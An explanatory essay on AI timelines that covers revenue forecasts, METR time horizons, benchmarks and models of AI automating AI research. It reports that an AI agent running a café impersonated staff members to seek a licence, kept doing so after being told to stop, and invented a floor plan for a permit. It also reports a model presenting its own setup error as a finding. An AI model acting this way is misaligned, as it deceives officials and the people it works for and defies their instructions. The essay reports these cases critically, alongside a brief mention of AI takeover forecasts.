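Part of Erdil's reasoning rests on Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills people find easy are often hard for machines. Evolution shaped the brain to see, move and cope with untidy situations, and people do these things so well that they hardly notice the difficulty. Machines can beat people at long division with very little computation because the brain did not evolve for it. Erdil estimates that computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of research task an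 AI agent carries out. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on the tasks the brain is best adapted for.

If so, AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains it replaces. Erdil estimates that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹, as many as four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, then in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ operations per second, roughly ten times the power of all human brains. He considers this a natural point for AI's work to become more important to the economy than human work.

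The brain estimate is very rough, and AI would not have to match every brain on Earth to replace remote workers. Erdil notes that companies could reserve scarce computing power for replacing the most productive people. He replies that these advantages already exist and have not yet made AI especially lucrative. In early 2025 the industry earned roughly $10,000 a year per high-end chip, about the same as world output per person, and the figure had not risen since ChatGPT appeared.

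### Repeating Erdil's revenue forecast with Nvidia's latest figures

Erdil also looked for a trend he could extrapolate. No benchmark measures how close AI is to doing all remote work, and workers' share of American income is changing so slowly that extrapolating it would give a timeline of a century or more. He considers revenue the most reliable guide, and prefers Nvidia's because the company publishes quarterly accounts and sells chips to almost everyone who builds AI.

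Erdil then estimated the revenue that would correspond to full automation. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages, which comes to about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion worldwide. Most countries have fewer remote jobs, so he lowered the figure to $20 trillion.

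In April 2025, extending Nvidia's growth without any slowdown gave a date of 2032 or 2033. Erdil thought a slowdown much more likely. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but has doubled at most twice since, after inflation. Nvidia's growth had also become linear, with its annual rate of sales rising by about $20 billion every quarter. He therefore assumed that the growth rate would fall by about 30% each time revenue doubled.

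In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. That is an annual rate of about $463 billion. Reaching $20 trillion would take a 43-fold increase, or 5.4 doublings, which would happen in 2032 if revenue kept doubling every year.

With Erdil's slowdown, each doubling would take about 1.43 times as long as the one before (1 ÷ 0.7). The last took a year, so the next five would take about 1.4, 2.0, 2.9, 4.2 and 5.9 years. After those 16.5 years, revenue would be $14.8 trillion. The remaining part of a doubling would take another 3.3 years, which puts the date in 2046, close to Erdil's original median.

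| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Years from late 2026 | Nvidia's revenue reaches $20 trillion a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2032 |
| 20% | 12 | 2038 |
| 30% (Erdil's assumption) | 20 | 2046 |
| 40% | 38 | 2064 |

So the answer depends almost entirely on the size and timing of the slowdown. A 20% slowdown now implies a wait of only 12 years. Erdil wrote that the exact figure of 30% did not matter to his broader conclusion because any slowdown would imply a wait of several decades, but that is no longer true. If Nvidia doubles its revenue once more by late 2027 and only then starts to slow by 30% per doubling, it reaches the threshold in 2040 instead of 2046.

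So far the slowdown has not come. Over the past year, Nvidia's annualized sales rose by almost $60 billion each quarter, three times the pace that Erdil had called linear. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic kept more than doubling their revenue each year after it had reached billions of dollars, whereas software companies usually stop growing that fast within a year or two of finding their market.

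A slowdown could still come suddenly, as it did for internet companies after 2000. Nvidia's customers are buying chips in the hope of future profits, which may not come. If Nvidia's revenue doubled only twice more over the next 25 years, it would be about $1.9 trillion in 2051, less than a tenth of the threshold.

The $20 trillion threshold may also be too high. AI that does a job for a tenth of the wage might automate all remote work without ever earning close to what people earned for it, and Erdil's method would then give too late a date. The AI Futures Project also extends revenue trends, but its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programming, partly because the group's Automated Coder milestone is easier to match to a speed-up than to a level of revenue.

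Some forecasters expect AI to arrive much sooner because it would first automate AI research and then improve itself. Erdil gives only about a 10% chance that this makes progress in algorithms ten times faster within a decade.

### Hanson's century

In 1983 Hanson, a 25-year-old physics student, read about dramatic new demonstrations of AI and concluded that machines must be close to matching human thought. He left university for Silicon Valley and spent nine years in AI research. He now thinks he was quite wrong. He writes that similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and that people keep misjudging how far AI has to go because their own minds feel much simpler than they are.

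He prefers to look at who gets paid. The world economy pays far more for human work than for machines, far more for machines than for computers, and far more for computers than for AI. AI's share had long been very low and was rising very slowly, which is why his median estimate was as late as 2150. He admitted wide uncertainty but was "pretty sure" that it would not come within thirty years, and offered to bet on that.

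Hanson had held much the same view for a decade before he gave the 2150 estimate. In 2012 he used AI researchers' estimates of progress in their own fields to conclude that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries. He still thought so in his 2019 conversation with AI Impacts. His article with the 2150 estimate mentions GPT-3 and DALL-E as programs then in the news, so it dates from the early 2020s. The first large language models had therefore not changed his mind, but he was writing before AI companies had large revenues.

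In the 2019 conversation, Hanson explained why he gives little weight to the possibility that AI will arrive surprisingly early. If AI could arrive in a single leap, an average wait of 200 years would still mean a 1 in 200 chance every year. He expects small steps instead, like those that made locomotives faster and more efficient. If 70 years of small steps have brought researchers only halfway, they will almost certainly not finish in the next five. The weak point is the assumption that they are only halfway, because no one has a good measure of how far there is to go. Hanson relied on experienced researchers, who in 2019 uniformly said they were not close.

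Hanson also distrusted researchers' forecasts of 40 or 50 years because he thought their answers were inconsistent. They gave much later dates when asked about most people losing their jobs than when asked about computers being able to do almost everything. Kapoor and Narayanan could explain this gap as diffusion, because employers would take decades to use what the computers could do.

By Hanson's own test of who gets paid, AI's share of the economy remains small. Erdil's figures imply a world economy of roughly $110 trillion. Nvidia's annual rate of sales is about 0.4% of that, and Anthropic's is about 0.06%. But Hanson's other observation, that the share is rising very slowly, is out of date. Measured by Nvidia's sales, it has roughly doubled in the past year. At that rate, it would go from 0.4% to more than 25% in six years, so its current size is a poor guide to when it will become large.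 For the share to reach 25% only in 2150, its growth would have to slow to an average of little more than 3% a year.

Spending on AI may also understate what it contributes, because its price falls so quickly. *Import AI 459* (Clark, 2026) describes an attempt to measure the output of the American AI sector that accounts for models getting better and cheaper. On that measure, output grew by about 2,270% in 2025, or roughly 24-fold, while conventional statistics showed the sector growing slowly in money terms. The result depends on assumptions about how fast training gets cheaper, and it does not mean that AI's value to customers rose 24-fold. Still, a technology can take over a great deal of work without accounting for a large share of the world's income.

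The failed predictions since 1950 are a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident that human-level AI is close, but a weaker reason to expect it to arrive as late as 2150. Earlier enthusiasts mostly had demonstrations as evidence. Hanson asked for evidence that people would pay for the work, and they now pay one company $17 billion a quarter.

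## How fast are AI systems improving, and where do they still fail?

Revenue shows that people will pay for AI, but not how difficult a task AI can do. The most widely cited measure of difficulty comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed rating each AI by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so an AI with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less time.

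### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length as the average time of those who succeed. It then gives an AI agent six tries at each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 80% horizon is shorter, because agents are more reliable on shorter tasks.

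The curve is logistic. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the odds of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours are (*h* ÷ *t*)^*β*, where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and *β* is 1, the odds are even at 16 hours, 4 to 1 (80%) at four hours, and 99 to 1 (99%) at about ten minutes. To reach 99% reliability on 16-hour tasks, the horizon would have to grow 99-fold, which would take a little over two years if it doubled every four months.

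GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success rate varied widely among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Wiblin points out that repeated attempts can solve the tasks an AI sometimes gets right, but a company still needs people for those the AI never solves.

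The human times also make AI look better than it would in most workplaces. METR's professionals start each task with no background, like new hires. Wiblin thinks someone who knew the software well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time.

### From hours to a working week

Until the middle of 2024, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. Since then it has doubled about every four months, an eightfold increase each year. METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that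 pace it would grow tenfold in a year.

METR had to add much longer tasks to get this result. Understanding AI explains that METR can only place a model on the scale using both tasks the model solves and tasks it fails, and by early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that models failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in the old set that would take people more than eight hours. METR could say only that this model's horizon probably lay between 5 and 66 hours. In May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

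Timing people on longer tasks takes a lot of work. Three attempts at a 40-hour task take three weeks of a professional's time, and some attempts fail. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and had to estimate the times for the rest.

These problems affect the length of the horizon more than its rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 2.3-fold error shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about five months. The analysis could not rule out that METR timed stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time as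 well.

A tenfold increase in time horizon is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it can't explain the growth since August 2025, when GPT-5's horizon was already over two hours.

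### A second measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from about 40 benchmarks (standard tests) and does not depend on how long tasks take humans. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how researchers can use it to compare models that never took the same tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

According to Epoch AI, the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning (or "thinking") models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. It reached 162 in June 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra later scored 166. A point on the index does not correspond to any fixed amount of work, so the index is better for comparing the speed of progress in different years than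 for predicting what a model scoring 180 could do.

Progress on both measures sped up when reasoning models arrived, but both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three: the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests. Progress was steady on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. However, Epoch had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results to compare. It warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

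### New ideas in mathematics

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points, among a given number on a flat surface, can be exactly one unit apart. Wiblin reports that the model listed possible approaches and tried them until one worked. The result is partial evidence against a common objection to benchmark scores, that models only recombine what people have already written. However, all the ingredients were already in the mathematical literature, so a sceptic could still call it recombination.

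The results of the autumn are harder to dismiss in this way:

- **The Unique Games Conjecture** concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It says that telling puzzles where some solution satisfies nearly all the rules from puzzles where every solution breaks nearly all of them is at least as hard as any problem whose answers are easy to check. OpenAI released an AI proof on 6 October.
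- **VP versus VNP** asks whether some formulas that are easy to define take an unmanageable number of steps to compute. The answer is yes: no method can compute the permanent, a close relative of the determinant of a matrix, with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November.
- **The Riemann hypothesis** says that all the non-trivial zeros of a function called the zeta function lie on a single line, which keeps the number of primes below any given point very close to a smooth estimate. It dates from 1859, and a proof made with AI settled it in November.

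Scott Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, describes the first of these proofs in *The Mathocalypse* and the VP versus VNP proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. He reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said its proof introduces a completely new construction. AI systems can therefore produce ideas that specialists had looked for and not found. Erdil and Hanson forecast long timelines before AI systems could do this, and people who expect AGI to take decades can no longer argue that machines lack originality.

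### Why training favours answers that a computer can check

Mathematics and programming suit a training method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. A test can show within seconds whether code works, and Lean, a program that checks proofs, can confirm that every step follows from the last. A proof can even be checked before its written version is public. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of an AI proof in theoretical physics while the 1,147-page written version remained unreleased.

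A café manager learns much more slowly. If she changes the menu in March and sales rise in April, the cause could be the menu, the weather or a new office next door, and she can't repeat April a thousand times to find out. Learning to choose a research topic or a business strategy is slow too, because the results come late and many other things affect them.

Developers can instead ask people to grade such work, but people are slow and expensive and often disagree. They can also use AI models as graders, which is fast but unreliable when grading takes judgement. In Epoch AI's tests of office work, models rated their own output above better work by humans.

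Wiblin notes that AI companies have also put more effort into coding than into any other skill, because programmers are expensive and better coding models speed up the companies' own research. The gap between coding and other work may therefore narrow once companies focus on the other work.

### Offices, a café and a shop

In October, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks drawn from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the same standard as for an employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

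The models often failed because of poor judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. But Epoch removed an easier chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

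*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including newer ones. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

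For its November update, METR also tested models on work that needs judgement. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AA-Briefcase, a benchmark that appeared in the summer of 2026, sets a month's work in fields such as product management and industry strategy. Models have to sort through thousands of disorganised files and balance the demands of different people. The best model, Claude Fable, met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time. This score can't be compared directly with the 82% because the two count success differently. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each with a probability of 84%, independently of the others, it will meet all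 20 only 3% of the time (0.84²⁰ ≈ 0.03). If the probability for each requirement rose to 97%, the chance of meeting all 20 would be 54%. Models could therefore improve steadily for years with little effect on the all-or-nothing score, and then start completing whole jobs quite suddenly.

AI agents score higher on simulated jobs. ORGWorld tests agents on nine-hour workdays in which their duties change and they must follow the organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).

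The most realistic experiments are a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco, which Andon Labs set up for AI agents to run and Wiblin reviewed in July 2026. The café's agent had hired two baristas, found an electricity supplier and applied for permission to seat customers outdoors. But it invented the floor plan for that application, ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them, and sometimes missed the deadline for ordering the day's food. It also impersonated a member of Andon Labs' staff to seek an alcohol licence and, when told to stop, tried again under another employee's name.

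In two months the café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Many cafés with human managers also fail, and two businesses are too small a sample for a comparison. Wiblin thinks the shop's agent handles daily operations fairly well but gives almost no thought to long-term strategy.

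### Is the gap closing?

AI is also improving at messy work. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, the best models of mid-2025 ended with about $1,000, and the best models a year later ended with about $10,000. The designers think a good human player could make more than $60,000. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Anthropic's newest model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He still finds that it falls well behind people on parts of many tasks, though no longer mainly because of simple errors.

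Improvement alone doesn't show that AI performance on messy tasks is catching up with performance on clean ones. Wiblin argues that no existing test can settle this, because the two kinds of task have no common unit. For example, a dollar earned by running a vending machine can't be compared with a point on a coding test.

Progress could be measured in time horizons for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. He estimates from benchmark scores that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compares the same models on both measures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June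 to October than the benchmark trend predicts, so the gap was widening.

The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not a METR measurement. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth were, no AI could reach 80% on the whole set. The trend also covers only four months at one company.

Other evidence is mixed. METR found that horizons in several other fields were also growing exponentially from different starting points, which would keep the ratio between clean and messy work roughly constant. On Epoch's office tasks, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% between the October and November reports, while OpenAI's stayed at 65%. AI is getting better at messy work, but nobody has shown that the gap between clean and messy work is closing.

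Several results would show that AI is getting better at real work. The length of the real work tasks AI can complete, measured the same way at several companies, could grow faster than METR's time horizon. Epoch could hand over one task after another to AI. Wiblin would be most impressed if Andon Labs' AI-run businesses started making a profit while competing with human managers.

A large gap need not mean a long delay. If the horizon for real work is 33 times shorter than the benchmark horizon but also doubles every four months, it is only five doublings, or about 20 months, behind. The growth rate affects the timing far more than the present gap does. The table starts from the 12 minutes implied by Naam's figures for OpenAI and shows when AI would complete, with 80% reliability, work that takes a person a working week (40 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours).

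| Horizon for real work doubles every | One working week | One working year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2029 | 2031 |
| 1 year | 2034 | 2040 |
| 2 years | 2042 | 2053 |
| 4 years | 2057 | 2080 |

Erdil's estimate that remote work will be automated around 2045 would fit a horizon for real work that doubles every 16 or 17 months. For AI to remain unable to do year-long tasks until 2076 or later, that horizon would have to double only about once every four years, twelve times more slowly than METR's.

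Growth could be this slow if messy work needs an ability that current training does not provide. That ability may be learning on the job, since a person who runs a café badly in the first month usually does better by the sixth. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test based on a complex board game, which suggests that AI still struggles to learn from experience. A breakthrough in that ability would bring the dates much closer.

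If the gap lasts, it would protect managers' jobs better than it would protect computer networks. Hacking is among the tasks best suited to current training methods, because an attempt to break into a network either works or fails, often within minutes.

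## Could AI that does AI research cause a sudden jump in ability?

AI research is largely programming and running experiments, so it suits current training methods almost as well as hacking does. If AI took over that research, each improved system could build a better one, and progress that would take people decades might take months. Most forecasters who expect a threat within years rely on this software feedback loop, which wouldn't need more chips. Whether it would cause a sudden jump depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find and how much computing power researchers need to test their ideas.

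### From Good to Christiano

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would probably build the first machine of this kind before the end of the 20th century.

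In 2008 Hanson debated the speed of such an explosion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky expected one AI to far surpass everything else within weeks or even hours. He argued that an AI could redesign its own mind, whereas scientists have improved their tools and methods for centuries but can't redesign their brains. Hanson replied that ability comes from many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which no single insight can supply. Teams also copy and buy from one another, so he doubted that any project could get far ahead of the rest.

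The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that many companies will be trying to build AI that speeds up research, so AI that is mediocre at research will come before AI that is excellent at it. The mediocre AI would already have sped up progress by the time the excellent AI arrived, which makes a leap from ordinary life to superintelligence unlikely.

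Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be faster than anything in economic history. He defined it as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at its current rate of about 3%, the world economy takes more than 20 years to double. His view therefore doesn't support the expectation that AI will remain an ordinary economic disruption until 2050.

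Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. That would leave little or no time for the economic boom he had expected to come first.

### When the loop speeds up and when it slows down

Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed number of chips, and let *R* be research effort. A simple model of progress is:

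growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^*a* × *A*^(−*b*)

Here *k* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra effort helps. If *a* is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 0.3, once software quality has doubled, the same effort makes it grow only 81% as fast (2^−0.3).

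Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort from the same chips, so *R* is proportional to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(*a* − *b*)

If *a* is greater than *b*, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If *b* is greater, the growth rate falls, even though better AI is doing more and more research. If they are equal, growth stays at the same percentage each year.

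With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3, growth becomes 1.23 times as fast each time software quality doubles, so each doubling takes 81% as long as the one before. If the values are swapped, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

| | *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.3 | *a* = *b* | *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
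| Fifth doubling | 5 months | 12 months | 28 months |
| Tenth doubling | 8 weeks | 12 months | 6.5 years |
| Time for all ten (about 1,000-fold) | 4.7 years | 10 years | 30 years |

When *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.3, the formula predicts infinitely good software after about 5.3 years. That can't happen, because there must be a limit to how much a chip can do. As software approached the limit, *b* would rise and growth would slow. A loop could therefore run very fast for a while and then stop. The size of the jump would depend on how far today's software is from the limit.

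The ratio *a* ÷ *b* determines whether the loop speeds up or slows down, and researchers have tried to estimate it from past progress. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found a ratio of about 0.8 for a leading chess program, which would make the loop slow down, and about 1.4 for computer vision, which would make it speed up. Davidson and Houlden (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* That range includes both examples in the table, which have ratios of 2 and 0.5.

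Davidson and Houlden estimate that, once AI has fully automated AI research, there is about a 60% chance that it makes three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it makes ten years of progress in that time. Erdil gives a lower figure, a 10% chance that algorithms improve ten times faster within a decade, but his estimate also allows for the possibility that nobody automates AI research in that decade. If the chance of full automation within a decade were 50%, Davidson and Houlden's 20% would also become 10%. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about when AI research will be fully automated.

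### Scarce computing power for experiments

The formula assumes that AI can do research by thinking alone, but a company has to train a model with a new method to find out whether it works, and that takes chips. Suppose a project takes ten days, five for thinking and programming and five for waiting while experiments run. AI that thinks and programs ten times faster would cut the project to 5.5 days. Even if AI did that work instantly, the experiments would still take five days, so the project could never go more than twice as fast.

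How much this weakens the loop depends on whether extra thought can replace experiments. Economists often assume that two inputs matter equally and can partly replace each other, so that research effort is the square root of labour times the square root of computing power. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling AI labour raises research effort by only 41%. This halves the effect of *a*. If *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3, the halved *a* equals *b*, so growth continues at a steady rate instead of speeding up.

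If thought can't replace experiments at all, research effort stops rising once computing power becomes the limit. Each doubling of software quality then takes 23% longer than the last, as it did with the values swapped. So the same software and AI researchers could produce a thousand-fold improvement in 4.7, 10 or 30 years, depending on how much the research depends on computing power.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily AI companies can replace computing power with labour. Companies could do so easily in the baseline model, but hardly at all in a second model that accounted for the growing size of the experiments that matter. The results differ because better software has two opposite effects on the need for chips. It reduces the computing power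 needed for an experiment of a given size, but researchers may need bigger experiments to learn anything about the best AI models.

Better judgement can also get more research out of the same chips, because a researcher who picks more promising experiments needs to run fewer of them. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which the AI Futures Project cited in August, suggest that Claude Opus 5 is as good as human experts at choosing promising ideas on tasks whose results are easy to check. These results don't establish how well it would choose experiments on the largest models, where a bad choice wastes the most computing power.

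Even if a shortage of computing power stops the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, AI will keep improving. Nvidia's sales doubled in the past year, and every new data centre adds chips for experiments. The shortage makes a jump within months less likely, but it is weak evidence that a serious threat is at least 50 years away.

### The AI Futures Project's coding model

The AI Futures Project based its August 2026 forecast on the "coding speedup", which is how much faster AI makes the software engineers at a leading AI company. A speedup of 1x means AI doesn't help, so the group subtracts 1 from the speedup and assumes that the result grows exponentially. The forecast ends at the group's Automated Coder milestone.

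Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, chose these inputs:

- AI now makes programmers twice as fast, so the speedup minus 1 is 1.
- That number doubles every five months.
- The milestone corresponds to a speedup of 20x, so the number has to reach 19.

Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19). If each doubling takes five months, the milestone arrives after about 21 months, in May 2028. If each takes ten months, it arrives after about 42 months, in early 2030.

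Raising the target to 32x, as the group's full model does, adds less than four months. The doubling time and the present speedup matter much more, and both are hard to measure. A METR study found a speedup of only 1.04x to 1.2x, although METR thinks these figures are too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated 4x. Kokotajlo's figure of 2x is a judgement between these estimates.

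| Speedup now | Excess over 1 doubles every | Months to 20x | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 10 months | 42 | early 2030 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.2x | 10 months | 66 | early 2032 |

The five-month doubling time also comes partly from Anthropic staff's estimates about themselves, which rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The excess over 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the newest model was unusually strong, and then to five because colleagues he respects thought progress was slower. The growth rate is still useful if staff always exaggerate by the same proportion, but not if their enthusiasm is growing as well.

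Other models give later dates. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a model with only eight parameters that predicts 99% of AI research will be automated around 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. The AI Futures Project's dates could also prove too early if a government or company deliberately slowed development, because the project assumes development will go as fast as is technically feasible.

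An Automated Coder can write the software for any experiment, but it is not a superintelligence, and people might still have to decide which experiments are worth running. For the later stages, the full model also estimates "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas. In August the group added the time needed to train a new AI system, because a better training method has no effect until a company has trained a system with it. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

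The forecast was out of date in less than three months. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, a figure the group calculated from METR's study of AI research there. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, a speedup that large by then had less than a 4% chance. All of the group's forecasters now expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027.

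### Has the loop started at Anthropic?

From August to October 2026, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

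METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. When it included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

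Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered a burst of progress at Anthropic earlier in the year and did not think AI research by AI explained it. The company had been behind on the index and may have just caught up. It may also have made an unusually large jump in the computing power used for training, which it couldn't keep repeating. Its Mythos model cost about five times as much to use as the previous one, which suggests it was much larger.

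METR had internal data that Todd lacked. It agreed that other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the ongoing acceleration. Lifland and colleagues get 1.7x by adding 80% of a 0.9 increase, or about 0.7, to a baseline of 1.

Outsiders can't check that step. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR also warns that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is still better evidence than a company's own account, because METR decided what to conclude and could say what kind of material was missing.

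Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research. In November it told investors it "may imminently meet" that threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed an early warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

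### How much faster would researchers have to be?

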